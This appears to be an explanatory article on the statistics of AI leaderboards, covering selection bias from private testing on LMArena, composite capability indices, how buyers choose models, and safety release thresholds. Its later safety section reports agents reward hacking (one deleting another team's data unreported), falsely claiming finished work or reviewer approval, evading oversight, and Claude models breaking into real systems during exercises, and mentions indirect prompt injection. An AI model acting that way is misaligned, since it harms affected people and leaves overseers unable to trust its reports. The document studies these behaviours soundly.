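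Cohere then submitted two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If their intervals were about as wide as the smaller model's, the gap was about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it was probably real. Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the extremes of what the versions obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

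### Fresh votes and real differences

LMArena argues that selection bias soon disappears because the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release. If a model has n votes from before its release and m fresh ones, and Arena pools them, the remaining bias is roughly

original bias × n / (n + m).

When the best of 50 identical copies is selected after 3,000 votes each, its score has a bias of 14.3 points. The score published on launch day contains the whole bias because there are no fresh votes yet. The bias falls to 8.6 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to 1.4 points after 27,000. Arena could remove it completely by discarding the earlier votes, but a score based on 2,000 fresh votes would have a margin of about ±15 points.

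In practice, the variants a company tests are rarely identical. They may come from different training runs or data, and some really are better. If their true strengths have a standard deviation of σ and their scores have a standard error of s, the observed scores have a standard deviation of

√(σ² + s²).

If the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of σ = 20 points and each score has a standard error of s = 6.34 points, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²), or 21 points. The best of 50 variants will then score about 47 points above the average variant. Of this lead, a share of σ²/(σ² + s²), or 91%, is real, so the chosen variant is about 43 points stronger than the average and its score is only about 4 points too high.

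Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 56 points for the same example. They call all of it bias and conclude that the bias does not vanish as votes accumulate. But most of this gain would remain with fresh votes, so it isn't an error in the score. LMArena considers such selection a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In a statement quoted by The Logic, LMArena said that learning which variant the community prefers "doesn't mean the leaderboard is biased".

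That defence works for a customer who wants to know which available model Arena's voters prefer, but less well for someone who uses the ranking to judge which company generally builds better models. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could choose from several variants while the competitor entered only one. The winning model may be better than its competitor even though the average model in its family is worse.

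### Tuning a model to Arena's users

A variant that Arena's voters prefer may not be better for other users. In the example with 50 variants, suppose three quarters of the real variance comes from traits that appeal only to Arena's voters, such as a chatty tone, and the rest from traits that all users value. Choosing the top scorer then raises the model's strength by about 43 points on Arena but only 11 points elsewhere. New Arena votes would still show the full 43-point gain, because the new voters share the old voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues did not measure this platform-specific share.

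A developer can also train a model on Arena's conversations. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may have overfitted to the formats and subjects that are popular there. To see how much such training could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They kept everything else the same. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

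| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, which would be a gain of about 205 points on Arena's scale. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed test scored by an automated judge rather than human votes, so the result does not show a 112% gain on Arena. The objection is fair, although Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena's users.

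A bigger problem is the lack of a suitable comparison. The Arena data replaced a mixture of maths, code, multilingual and instruction-following examples, and any large set of everyday conversations might also have raised the win rate. MMLU can't settle this, because it tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions and is a poor measure of whether a model has become a better assistant. Testing on open-ended prompts from a different group of users would have better shown whether the improvement was specific to Arena.

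Arena's prompts also repeat, which makes training on old ones more useful. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received through Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% including near-duplicates. Arena later limited votes from common prompts, which reduces the benefit of memorising them, but a developer can still learn what kinds of questions Arena's users tend to ask.

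### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Arena's table ranked a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental second, but this was not the model that Meta had made available for download. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta had tested 27 private variants before this result.

Willison (2025) reproduces the statement that LMArena issued on April 8 after questions from users. In it, LMArena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public inspection, promised to revise its policies and added the downloadable version to Arena, where it entered the table in 32nd place.

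Luck in choosing the best variant can't explain most of this 30-place difference. With 27 identical variants and 3,000 votes each, luck would add about 13 points, and in Cohere's experiment a 38-point gap covered only nine places. The simplest explanation is that the two versions were different models and Arena's voters strongly preferred one of them. More votes would have made the experimental version's score more precise, but people could not download that model.

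Arena's current rules allow a developer to have a new model listed up to two weeks before its full public release if Arena's visitors can already use it in ordinary chat. The developer must announce the plan publicly and confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the public version differs from the tested model, or does not appear within two weeks, Arena removes the listed model from the table until it can evaluate the public version. Developers must also keep a listed model available for at least 30 days.

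### Unequal sampling and access to data

Companies whose models appear more often also receive more conversations from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the platform's data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and another 41 models with fully open-source licences received 8.9%.

LMArena disputed a similar figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the smaller one leaves out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, which have more restrictive licences. The two open categories in the revised paper add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

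Private tests increase a company's share of the data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one private variant to 19.4% with three. Companies that run their own models also see every prompt Arena sends them, but a developer whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model.

Singh and colleagues also compared how often companies' models appeared, using the highest daily rate that any of a company's models reached. This was 34% for OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI and 3.3% for Reka. Taking the maximum exaggerates the differences, because a company with many models has more chances of an unusually high day. Each daily figure also comes from only 100 to 204 battles. OpenAI's 34% was for GPT-4.5 on February 28, 2025, one day after the date in the model's name, when Arena would have been collecting votes on it quickly.

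Even so, the differences are too large to be due to chance, and LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. Arena's reweighting can correct the scores for this, but companies whose models are shown less often still get fewer conversations.

### Retired models

Arena also retires models from battles. Its code listed 47 of 243 public models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 took part in an average of ten or fewer battles between March 3 and April 23, 2025. They call these 205 models "silently deprecated", though at least nine of them were also on the official list.

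Arena had retired about 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones, counting both official and silent retirements. The paper's statement that 64% of the silently retired models were open can make the difference between these rates look much larger than it is, because many of the models on Arena were open to begin with.

A retired model's score is based on the prompts users sent while it was active, but the mix of prompts changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that was unusually good at Russian would probably score higher today, but it no longer receives votes that could raise its score.

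Singh and colleagues illustrated the problem by simulating four models on two kinds of task. Retiring one model before the mix of tasks changed produced a completely different ranking. However, they gave the models extreme differences in ability, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first kind of task and 20% on the second. The simulation shows that retiring a model can change a ranking, but not how much retirement changed Arena's ranking.

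In a second simulation, the models split into groups that had never been compared with each other. A Bradley-Terry fit cannot rank models across such groups, because no chain of votes connects them. Such a split is less likely on Arena, which keeps a retired model's old votes in the calculation. A new model is connected to a retired one if they share an opponent, or if a longer chain of opponents links them.

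### Arena's rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy. LMArena answered that it had published its rules for unreleased models on March 1, 2024. Willison supported this in an April 2024 blog entry, which noted that the platform documented its use of anonymous names for such models. But LMArena also promised that a future version of the policy would state explicitly that every developer could test several variants, which the earlier version had apparently not done.

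Arena's policy, updated on April 30, 2026, does state this explicitly. The table compares the current rules with the five changes that Singh and colleagues recommended.

| Recommended change | Arena's rules |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers receive private results, and Arena publishes scores only for models that are available to the public |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Every developer may test several variants if Arena has capacity, with no stated limit |
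| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, have a newer version, or are worse and more expensive than several competitors |
| Choose the pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often |
| List all retired models | A public list records every model retired from battles |

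Arena fully adopted only the last of these. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so private models may still appear in up to 80%. Developers also receive conversation data from their private tests. But once Arena begins testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.

In its 2025 reply, LMArena planned to label a model's score provisional until it received 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before release. The rule Arena introduced on September 18, 2025 is broader and marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes. But the rules don't specify how many votes are enough, and the label doesn't show how many variants the developer tested, so readers can't estimate the selection bias from the published table.

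According to its changelog, Arena added OpenAI's image model gpt-image-2 to its tables on April 21, 2026, and updated the model's score on May 5 to reflect its whole user base. The entry does not give the size or direction of the change, so it can't be used to estimate how much early scores exceed later ones.

### Selective reporting on static benchmarks

Developers can select their best result on a static benchmark too, often without an outside organisation knowing how many attempts they made. Suppose a developer tests ten equally accurate versions of a model on the same 500 questions, and for any two versions, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions. The gap between two versions then has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above their average.

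New votes on Arena gradually remove this kind of luck. A static benchmark uses the same questions in every run, so if the chosen version happens to suit them, it keeps its advantage, and only new questions can show that the advantage was luck.

Choosing which benchmarks to report has a similar effect. Suppose two equally good models are compared on 20 independent benchmarks, and the gap between their scores has a standard error of 1.4 points on each. If one developer reports only the five results that most favor its model, that model will appear to lead on all five, by 1.7 points on average, even if every reported score is accurate. A reader would need the other 15 results to see that the models are equal.

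Developers also choose the settings, such as the wording of the prompt, the time allowed for reasoning and the number of attempts. In *Brittlebench*, an unfavorable paraphrase lowered GPT-5's score by several points, so a developer that tries several wordings for its own model but only the standard one for a competitor's could gain a lead that way. This can happen without dishonesty, because a company usually knows how to get the best from its own model and has less reason to spend time on someone else's.

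*SOTA or Luck?* corrects for lucky winners among the systems in the published table, but not for attempts that developers never submitted, so its correction does not solve this problem. An independent organisation can help by testing all models under the same rules and keeping the questions secret. *Benchmarking Is Broken* (Cheng et al., 2025) proposes PeerBench, a system that regularly renews its questions and delays their publication. New questions remove the advantage of having selected a model on the old ones, but developers could select again if they can see private scores on the new ones.

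### What the public record can show

The number of private models shows how many a company could choose from, but not why it tested them. Meta might have wanted a high rank, feedback on its training methods, or conversations for further training. LMArena says larger companies submit more models because they develop more. Nothing in the record shows that Meta chose the experimental Maverick because it had the highest score of the 27 private models.

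The timing of releases is also hard to interpret. Google's Gemini Exp 1114 reached first place on November 14, 2024. An OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and Google regained first place with Gemini Exp 1121 the next day. Singh and colleagues consider it unlikely that a company could regain the lead so quickly without testing several variants at once. They may be right, but even if Google did so, that doesn't show how much of either Gemini model's score came from luck.

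Singh and colleagues also point out that companies with more models on Arena tend to have higher top scores. This is partly because the highest of 20 scores will usually be above the highest of two. Large companies also have more money, staff and computing power, so they would probably have stronger models even if Arena banned private testing.

After LMArena's reply, Singh and colleagues again presented their main findings on private testing, data access, overfitting and model retirement, including the experiment with identical copies, in their slides for the 2025 NeurIPS conference. But the slides add no private scores, which are needed to measure the effect.

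Arena has those scores and could measure the effect of luck. For each model tested privately and then released unchanged, it could calculate one score from the votes cast before release and another from the votes cast after, then subtract the second from the first. With 3,000 votes in each period, the difference has a standard error of about 9 points for one model and 1.8 points for the average of 25 models. That is precise enough to detect the 10-point bias expected from choosing the highest-scoring of ten identical variants. If the variants' true strengths had a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected bias would be only about 3 points, and Arena would need around 70 models to detect it reliably.

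Scores can also change after a release because different people vote or ask different questions. Arena could check for this by making the same comparison for models whose developers had tested only one variant. If the scores of models chosen from many variants fell further than the scores of these models, the extra drop would estimate the bias from luck. To measure how much companies gain by tuning models to Arena's users, people outside Arena would have to compare the chosen variants with the rejected ones.

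## Choosing a model from a ranking

A company that needs a model has to pick one even if the ranking is uncertain. Whether the first-place model is truly the best matters less to the company than how far its choice might fall short of the best. Decision theorists call this shortfall regret, defined as the true strength of the best available model minus that of the chosen one. On Arena's scale, a regret of 10 points means the best model would win 514 of 1,000 votes against the chosen one, 1.4 percentage points more than an even split.

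### How much a wrong choice costs

Suppose two models truly differ by d points, and the measured gap has a standard error of s. A buyer who picks the higher score chooses the weaker model with probability Φ(−d/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve below x. The average regret is therefore

d × Φ(−d/s).

If each score has a margin of ±6 points and the errors are independent, s is 4.3.

| True gap in points | Chance of picking the weaker model | Average regret in points |
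|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

Mistakes are common when the models are nearly equal, but the chosen model is then only slightly worse than the best one. A larger gap makes a mistake more serious but also less likely. The average regret never exceeds 0.17 standard errors, which here is 0.7 points, or 0.1 percentage points of win rate. With only 1,000 votes per model, this limit rises to 2.6 points.

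Average regret is higher in a longer table, because there are more weaker models that could rank first by luck. If one model is better than 19 others that are equal to each other, and all 20 scores have margins of ±6, the average regret can reach about 3 points, which is only 0.4 percentage points of win rate.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues are more pessimistic, warning that acting on noisy rankings "can lead to misallocation and welfare loss", including unnecessary switching between models. They are right about switching, because a company that changes models has to rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests, which can easily cost more than a gain of a few points is worth. Their partial orders suit such a company because they rank a new model above the current one only when the data support it.

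A company that isn't already using a model has less reason to wait for a statistically significant lead. If one model leads by 7 points with a standard error of 5, and nothing else favors either model, there is about a 92% chance that the leader is truly better. The company should pick the leader if the prices are equal, even though the lead is not significant at the 5% level.

However, two models that a ranking can't separate are not necessarily close. With 1,000 votes each, the gap between two models has a margin of about ±30 rating points, so models tied in the table could differ by 4 percentage points in win rate. The regret from choosing the worse model is reliably small only when the intervals are narrow.

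### When a small error is expensive

These calculations assume that the buyer's loss grows with the gap in strength. That assumption fails when there is a prize for first place. In the first row of the table, noise places the better model below the weaker one 32% of the time, so its developer loses 32% of the prize on average, even though the models differ by only 2 points.

Publicity and investment can also depend on which model ranks first, even when its lead is small. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. It scored 161, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160. A buyer could safely ignore the one-point difference, but it would matter to an investor who backs whichever company is first.

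Regret can also be large for ordinary buyers if their work differs from the ranked prompts. Suppose two models tie on Arena, but one is 60 points better at reviewing a law firm's contracts. If the firm chooses the other, it gives up 8.5 percentage points of win rate, six times the loss from a 10-point error. Epoch AI similarly warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field.

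How testers treat refusals can matter as much as which prompts they choose. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis's index, with 64.9 points, when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. Fable 5's standing fell substantially where testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Those results are more relevant to a company that would use Fable 5 without Opus 4.8 as a fallback.

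### A procedure for choosing

A buyer can use a ranking to shorten the list and then settle the choice on other grounds:

1. Pick the ranking whose prompts and judges are closest to the intended use, and take its set of plausible winners.
2. Drop the models that fail a fixed requirement, such as availability, data protection or a safety standard.
3. Compare the remaining models on price or speed, and keep two or three finalists.
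4. Test the finalists on the company's own prompts.

If the second step removes the leader, the buyer should rebuild the set from the remaining models, because regret depends only on the models the buyer can use. Anyone choosing by the ECI was in this position during the weeks in June 2026 when Claude Fable 5 ranked first but access to it was suspended.

For the third step, the cost of a finished task is more useful than the price per token, because some models use many more tokens than others. Artificial Analysis (2026) added per-task measures to its index in June. In November, it reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon was slightly ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task, so a buyer who trusts that index should prefer Neon. But Carbon led Neon by 15 points in Arena's November text table. A buyer whose users resemble Arena's visitors has to decide whether a 52.2% win rate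 over Neon is worth paying about 20% more.

The final test should use the provider, instructions and settings that the company will use in practice. Epoch AI's benchmark results sometimes differed from other organisations', which it attributed to evaluation settings such as the prompt and temperature.

Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the job site Indeed (2026) recommends running every input several times and then bootstrapping the inputs. It chose this method after simulating five ways of resampling and checking how often each one's intervals contained the true value.

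### Testing whether a cheaper model is good enough

With enough data, the set of plausible winners will exclude a model that is only 3 points worse than the best, even if it costs a tenth as much. A non-inferiority test is more useful because it checks whether the cheaper model could be worse by more than the buyer is willing to accept.

The buyer decides how much lower a cheaper model's success rate can be before seeing the results. Suppose a company handles 100,000 requests a month, a cheaper model would save it $20,000 a month, and each additional failure costs $4 of staff time. The saving would pay for 5,000 more failures, so the company breaks even if the cheaper model's success rate is 5 percentage points lower.

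It tests both models on 400 of its own prompts. The expensive model succeeds on 344, or 86%, and the cheaper one on 338, or 84.5%. They differ on 40 prompts: the expensive model alone succeeds on 23 and the cheaper one alone on 17. The standard error of the gap is

√((0.10 − 0.015²)/400) = 1.6 percentage points.

Only a loss of quality matters here, so the company calculates a one-sided 95% limit, which uses 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. The cheaper model is 1.5 points worse in the sample and could plausibly be up to

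1.5 + 1.645 × 1.6 = 4.1 points

worse. This is less than 5, so the cheaper model passes. If the company had set a limit of 3 points, it would have failed.

An ordinary significance test is a poor substitute, because a small sample often shows no significant difference between very different models. Suppose the company had used 50 prompts, the expensive model had succeeded on 44 and the cheaper one on 41, and their results had differed on seven. The gap of 6 percentage points would not be significant, but the cheaper model could plausibly be up to 14.6 points worse.

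The number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

6.18 × D / (limit − true loss)²,

where D is the share of prompts on which exactly one model succeeds. For a D of 10%, this gives the following numbers.

| Largest acceptable loss | Prompts needed if the models are equal | Prompts needed if the cheaper model is 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 390 |
| 3 points | 690 | 1,500 |
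| 2 points | 1,500 | 6,200 |

To show in a preference test that a cheaper model is less than 10 Arena points worse than a more expensive one, a company would need about 7,500 direct comparisons, assuming the models are equally good and there are no ties. Showing that it is less than 50 points worse would take about 300. Most companies can therefore use their own preference tests to rule out a large loss in quality, but not a small one.

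### The Artificial Analysis index

Many buyers start from a composite index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. The Artificial Analysis website shows 95% confidence intervals for its image and video arenas. Its table of the index's tests gives no margin of error, but it lists each test's weight, number of tasks and number of repeats, which is enough to estimate one roughly.

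If errors on different tests are independent, the variance of the index is the sum of w²v over all the tests, where w is a test's weight and v is the variance of its score. CritPt, a set of 40 hard physics problems, has a weight of 10%, and every model attempts each problem five times. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error of the CritPt score is 6.1 percentage points if the variance between problems equals the variance between runs of the same problem. This alone would give the index a standard error of 0.6 points.

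Applying the same assumptions to the other tests gives the whole index a standard error of about 1.2 points, or a 95% margin of ±2.4. Four tests, with 40 to 132 tasks each, together carry half the weight but account for about 94% of this variance. Rerunning the index on the same tasks would give a margin of only about ±1.2. The true margins are probably somewhat wider, because the calculation treats the score on AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects with a weight of 15%, as exact.

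The gap between two models also has a margin of error of about ±2.4 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Gemini 4 Carbon was nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, when it took first place on October 28, 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Noise of this size can't explain that gap. A one-point gap between neighbours would mean very little, because it falls within the margin.

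### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses a formula from exam scoring to compare models that took different tests. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit that estimates all three from the benchmark results. The index reports C with a 90% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. A 95% interval would be about a fifth wider.

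The table shows some of the scores that Epoch AI used in an analysis of data from September 1, 2026. Epoch AI calculated the intervals with a bootstrap.

| Model | ECI score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
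| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 143.0 | 140.0 to 144.5 |

The intervals overstate the uncertainty about the order of the top models. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two models have no interval, and any error in the distance between them stretches or shrinks the scale for every other model. GPT-5.1, at 149.6, has an interval 2.3 points wide, while Fable 5's is 6.4 points wide. Some of the difference probably comes from an error that raises or lowers all the leading models together without changing their order.

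A gap in ECI points has no direct meaning for a buyer. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that Elo gaps translate into chances of winning, whereas the intervals on the ECI scale depend on modelling assumptions. However, the exam formula can convert ECI scores into expected scores on individual benchmarks. Between ECI 145 and 150, the expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 48% to 72% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. The same five-point gap can therefore matter much more on one task than on another, and it hardly matters on a benchmark that both models have almost solved.

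### New models, new tests and noise

A ranking can change because a better model arrives, because the organiser changes the tests, or because the scores are noisy. A reader can separate these causes by comparing the order of the same models before and after the change, using the same version of the index.

Most of the movement at the top in fall 2026 came from new models. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November, GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second, and Gemini 4 Neon came third. Carbon therefore fell from first place to fourth or lower within three weeks, although nothing suggests that it had become worse. On the ECI, *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Less than a week later, Epoch AI found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

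Five points is a substantial gain, because the highest ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year. If both scores had independent errors as large as Fable 5's in September, the gap would be about 1.8 standard errors. Errors shared by both scores would make the evidence stronger. New models now replace leaders quickly. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year from March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

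The changing order of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro shows the effect of noise. Fable 5 was one point ahead in June. GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points in the data behind Epoch AI's July analysis of GPT-4's lead, and Fable 5 was ahead again by 0.8 by September. Neither was a new model, but Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so results from other models can change a model's score even when its own data stay the same. New results or changes to the method may also have contributed.

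Changes to the tests can be harder to notice. Artificial Analysis used seven versions of its index between August and November 2026, and version 5.0 gave half the weight to new or replaced tests. An earlier update in January had lowered the top score from 73 to 50, The Decoder reported, and the three leading models scored 50, 49 and 48. Sebastian Raschka, who publishes a gallery of model designs, therefore stores the version and date with every score and uses the index only as a broad check.

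Both indices are precise enough to sort models into broad tiers. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 was almost 20 ECI points above Claude Haiku 4.5, so a buyer can be confident that Fable 5 is more capable and only has to decide whether the difference is worth the price. The 5-point gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 is about 2.1 standard errors if the errors are independent. That is good evidence for a buyer who had already shortlisted those two, but weaker evidence for one who chose the pair after seeing the table. The top four models were within 1.4 points of one another. A buyer choosing among them, or between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, should decide on price, speed and a test on their own prompts.

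## Safety comparisons and release thresholds

A company that picks the second-best of several capable models loses only the difference in performance between that model and the best one, which is usually small. But a safety limit applies to a model's own failure rate, which can't be determined from its rank. The safest of 15 models may still fail too often to release.

凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) describes a ranking of this kind that Arena published on December 3, 2026. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests, involving cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models, which worked as agents in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with no network connection. Other models then judged whether the agents had helped. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, came first, complying in 3.6%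 of runs. If a company's limit were 1%, all 15 models would fail.

To decide whether a model meets such a limit, a developer needs an upper bound on the model's true failure rate. The observed rate is not enough, because a model that sometimes fails can, by luck, produce no failures in the test.

### How many clean runs a threshold needs

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

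(1 − p)^n.

A test of n runs with no failures rules out any failure rate p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The cutoff is p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean runs, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs.

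Even a few failures raise the number considerably.

| Failures observed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Runs needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

A model that is only slightly better than the limit will usually fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, the chance of 3,000 runs without a failure is 22%. At 1 in 10,000 it is 74%. A developer that expects to pass should therefore plan a test with more runs that allows a few failures.

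The bound also holds only if the developer tests once. A model that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests ten small revisions that leave the failure rate unchanged, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The same selection bias inflates the best of several arena scores, and the remedy is to test the chosen version again on a fresh set of runs.

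Some failures are too rare for ordinary benchmarks to catch reliably. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic found three such incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one in 47,000. A benchmark with 1,000 runs under the same conditions would have about a 2% chance of including one. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Most of those transcripts came from settings where the models had no opportunity to cause such an incident, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate.

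### Grok 4.7 in two safety rankings

Arena's Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, and a ranking from the security company Gray Swan, launched in early December, give very different impressions of Grok 4.7. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people gave agents real work, and listed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. Grok 4.7 was third when only each leading lab's best model was counted.

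Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks without doing the task properly. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

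| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks as safer than Grok 4.7 in both the Arena and Gray Swan rankings. But Grok was near the top of Arena's 27 models and second from last among Gray Swan's 20.

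Sampling error does not explain this. Arena averaged 3,300 sessions per model. Gray Swan had far fewer scenarios, but the gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok is 46.8 percentage points, which is more than four standard errors even if each scenario counts as a single observation, however many times it ran.

A more likely explanation is that the two tests measure different behavior in different situations. Arena's index counts several kinds of misconduct in ordinary sessions, including false reports of finished work. Gray Swan writes scenarios in which cheating is possible and counts how often an agent cheats. Agents have little opportunity to misbehave in many ordinary sessions, and in about a quarter of Arena's agent sessions, the agent used no tools.

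Suppose 2% of ordinary sessions contain a tempting shortcut. Grok takes it 51% of the time, and another model takes it 4%. Grok then cheats in 1.0% of all its sessions, and the other model in 0.1%. If Grok also makes false reports in 3% of sessions and the other model in 5%, their totals are 4.0% and 5.1%. Grok would correctly rank higher on Arena and far lower on Gray Swan.

Serious misconduct is fairly rare in real coding sessions. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 sessions and found severe cases of agents evading oversight in about 2% and misrepresenting success in about another 2%. In some sessions, agents added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

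Petrova and Burden (2026) note in *Pressure Reveals Character* that many safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. A stronger agent finishes more tasks, so it has fewer occasions to claim falsely that it has finished. That could raise its position on Arena's index without making it more honest about the tasks it can't do.

A company where people supervise an agent's everyday work should probably give more weight to Arena's index, while one that leaves an agent alone overnight to make software tests pass should worry more about Gray Swan's result. Neither ranking covers every hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, although they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models.

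### Why 1,000 runs may be worth 114

The order near the top of Gray Swan's table is much less certain than Grok's place near the bottom. A model that cheats once in a scenario will often cheat there again, so the runs are clustered by scenario.

Each variant of a scenario ran five times. Assume that every scenario had eight variants, which makes 40 runs per scenario and 1,000 in total, and that the correlation between runs in the same scenario was 0.2. Both figures are assumptions made for illustration. The design effect is then

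1 + (40 − 1) × 0.2 = 8.8,

so the 1,000 runs are worth 1,000/8.8, or about 114 independent ones.

If all 1,000 runs were independent, the standard error of the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% would be

√((0.008 × 0.992 + 0.041 × 0.959)/1,000) = 0.69 percentage points.

The gap of 3.3 points would be 4.8 standard errors, which is very strong evidence. With 114 independent runs, the standard error rises to 2.0 points and the gap is only 1.6 standard errors, which is not significant at the 5% level.

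Faisal gives the published interval for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%, which suggests that these assumptions are reasonable. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. Five runs per scenario, or 125 in total, could produce the same width with almost no clustering. But every score would then be a multiple of 0.8 points, and the score of 4.1% is not, so at least some scenarios must have had more runs.

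Arena's December test provides a direct measure of clustering. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the least safe of the 15 models, complied in 44.2% of runs. If every run had the same independent chance, the model would have complied at least once in five tries for

1 − 0.558⁵ = 95%

of requests. 凤凰网 reports 68.3%. The model must therefore have complied with some requests nearly every time and refused others nearly every time. If the compliance rates for individual requests follow a beta distribution, a common choice for rates that vary, the correlation is about 0.53. The 3,675 runs are then worth about 1,180, and the margin of error on 44.2% is ±2.8 points instead of ±1.6.

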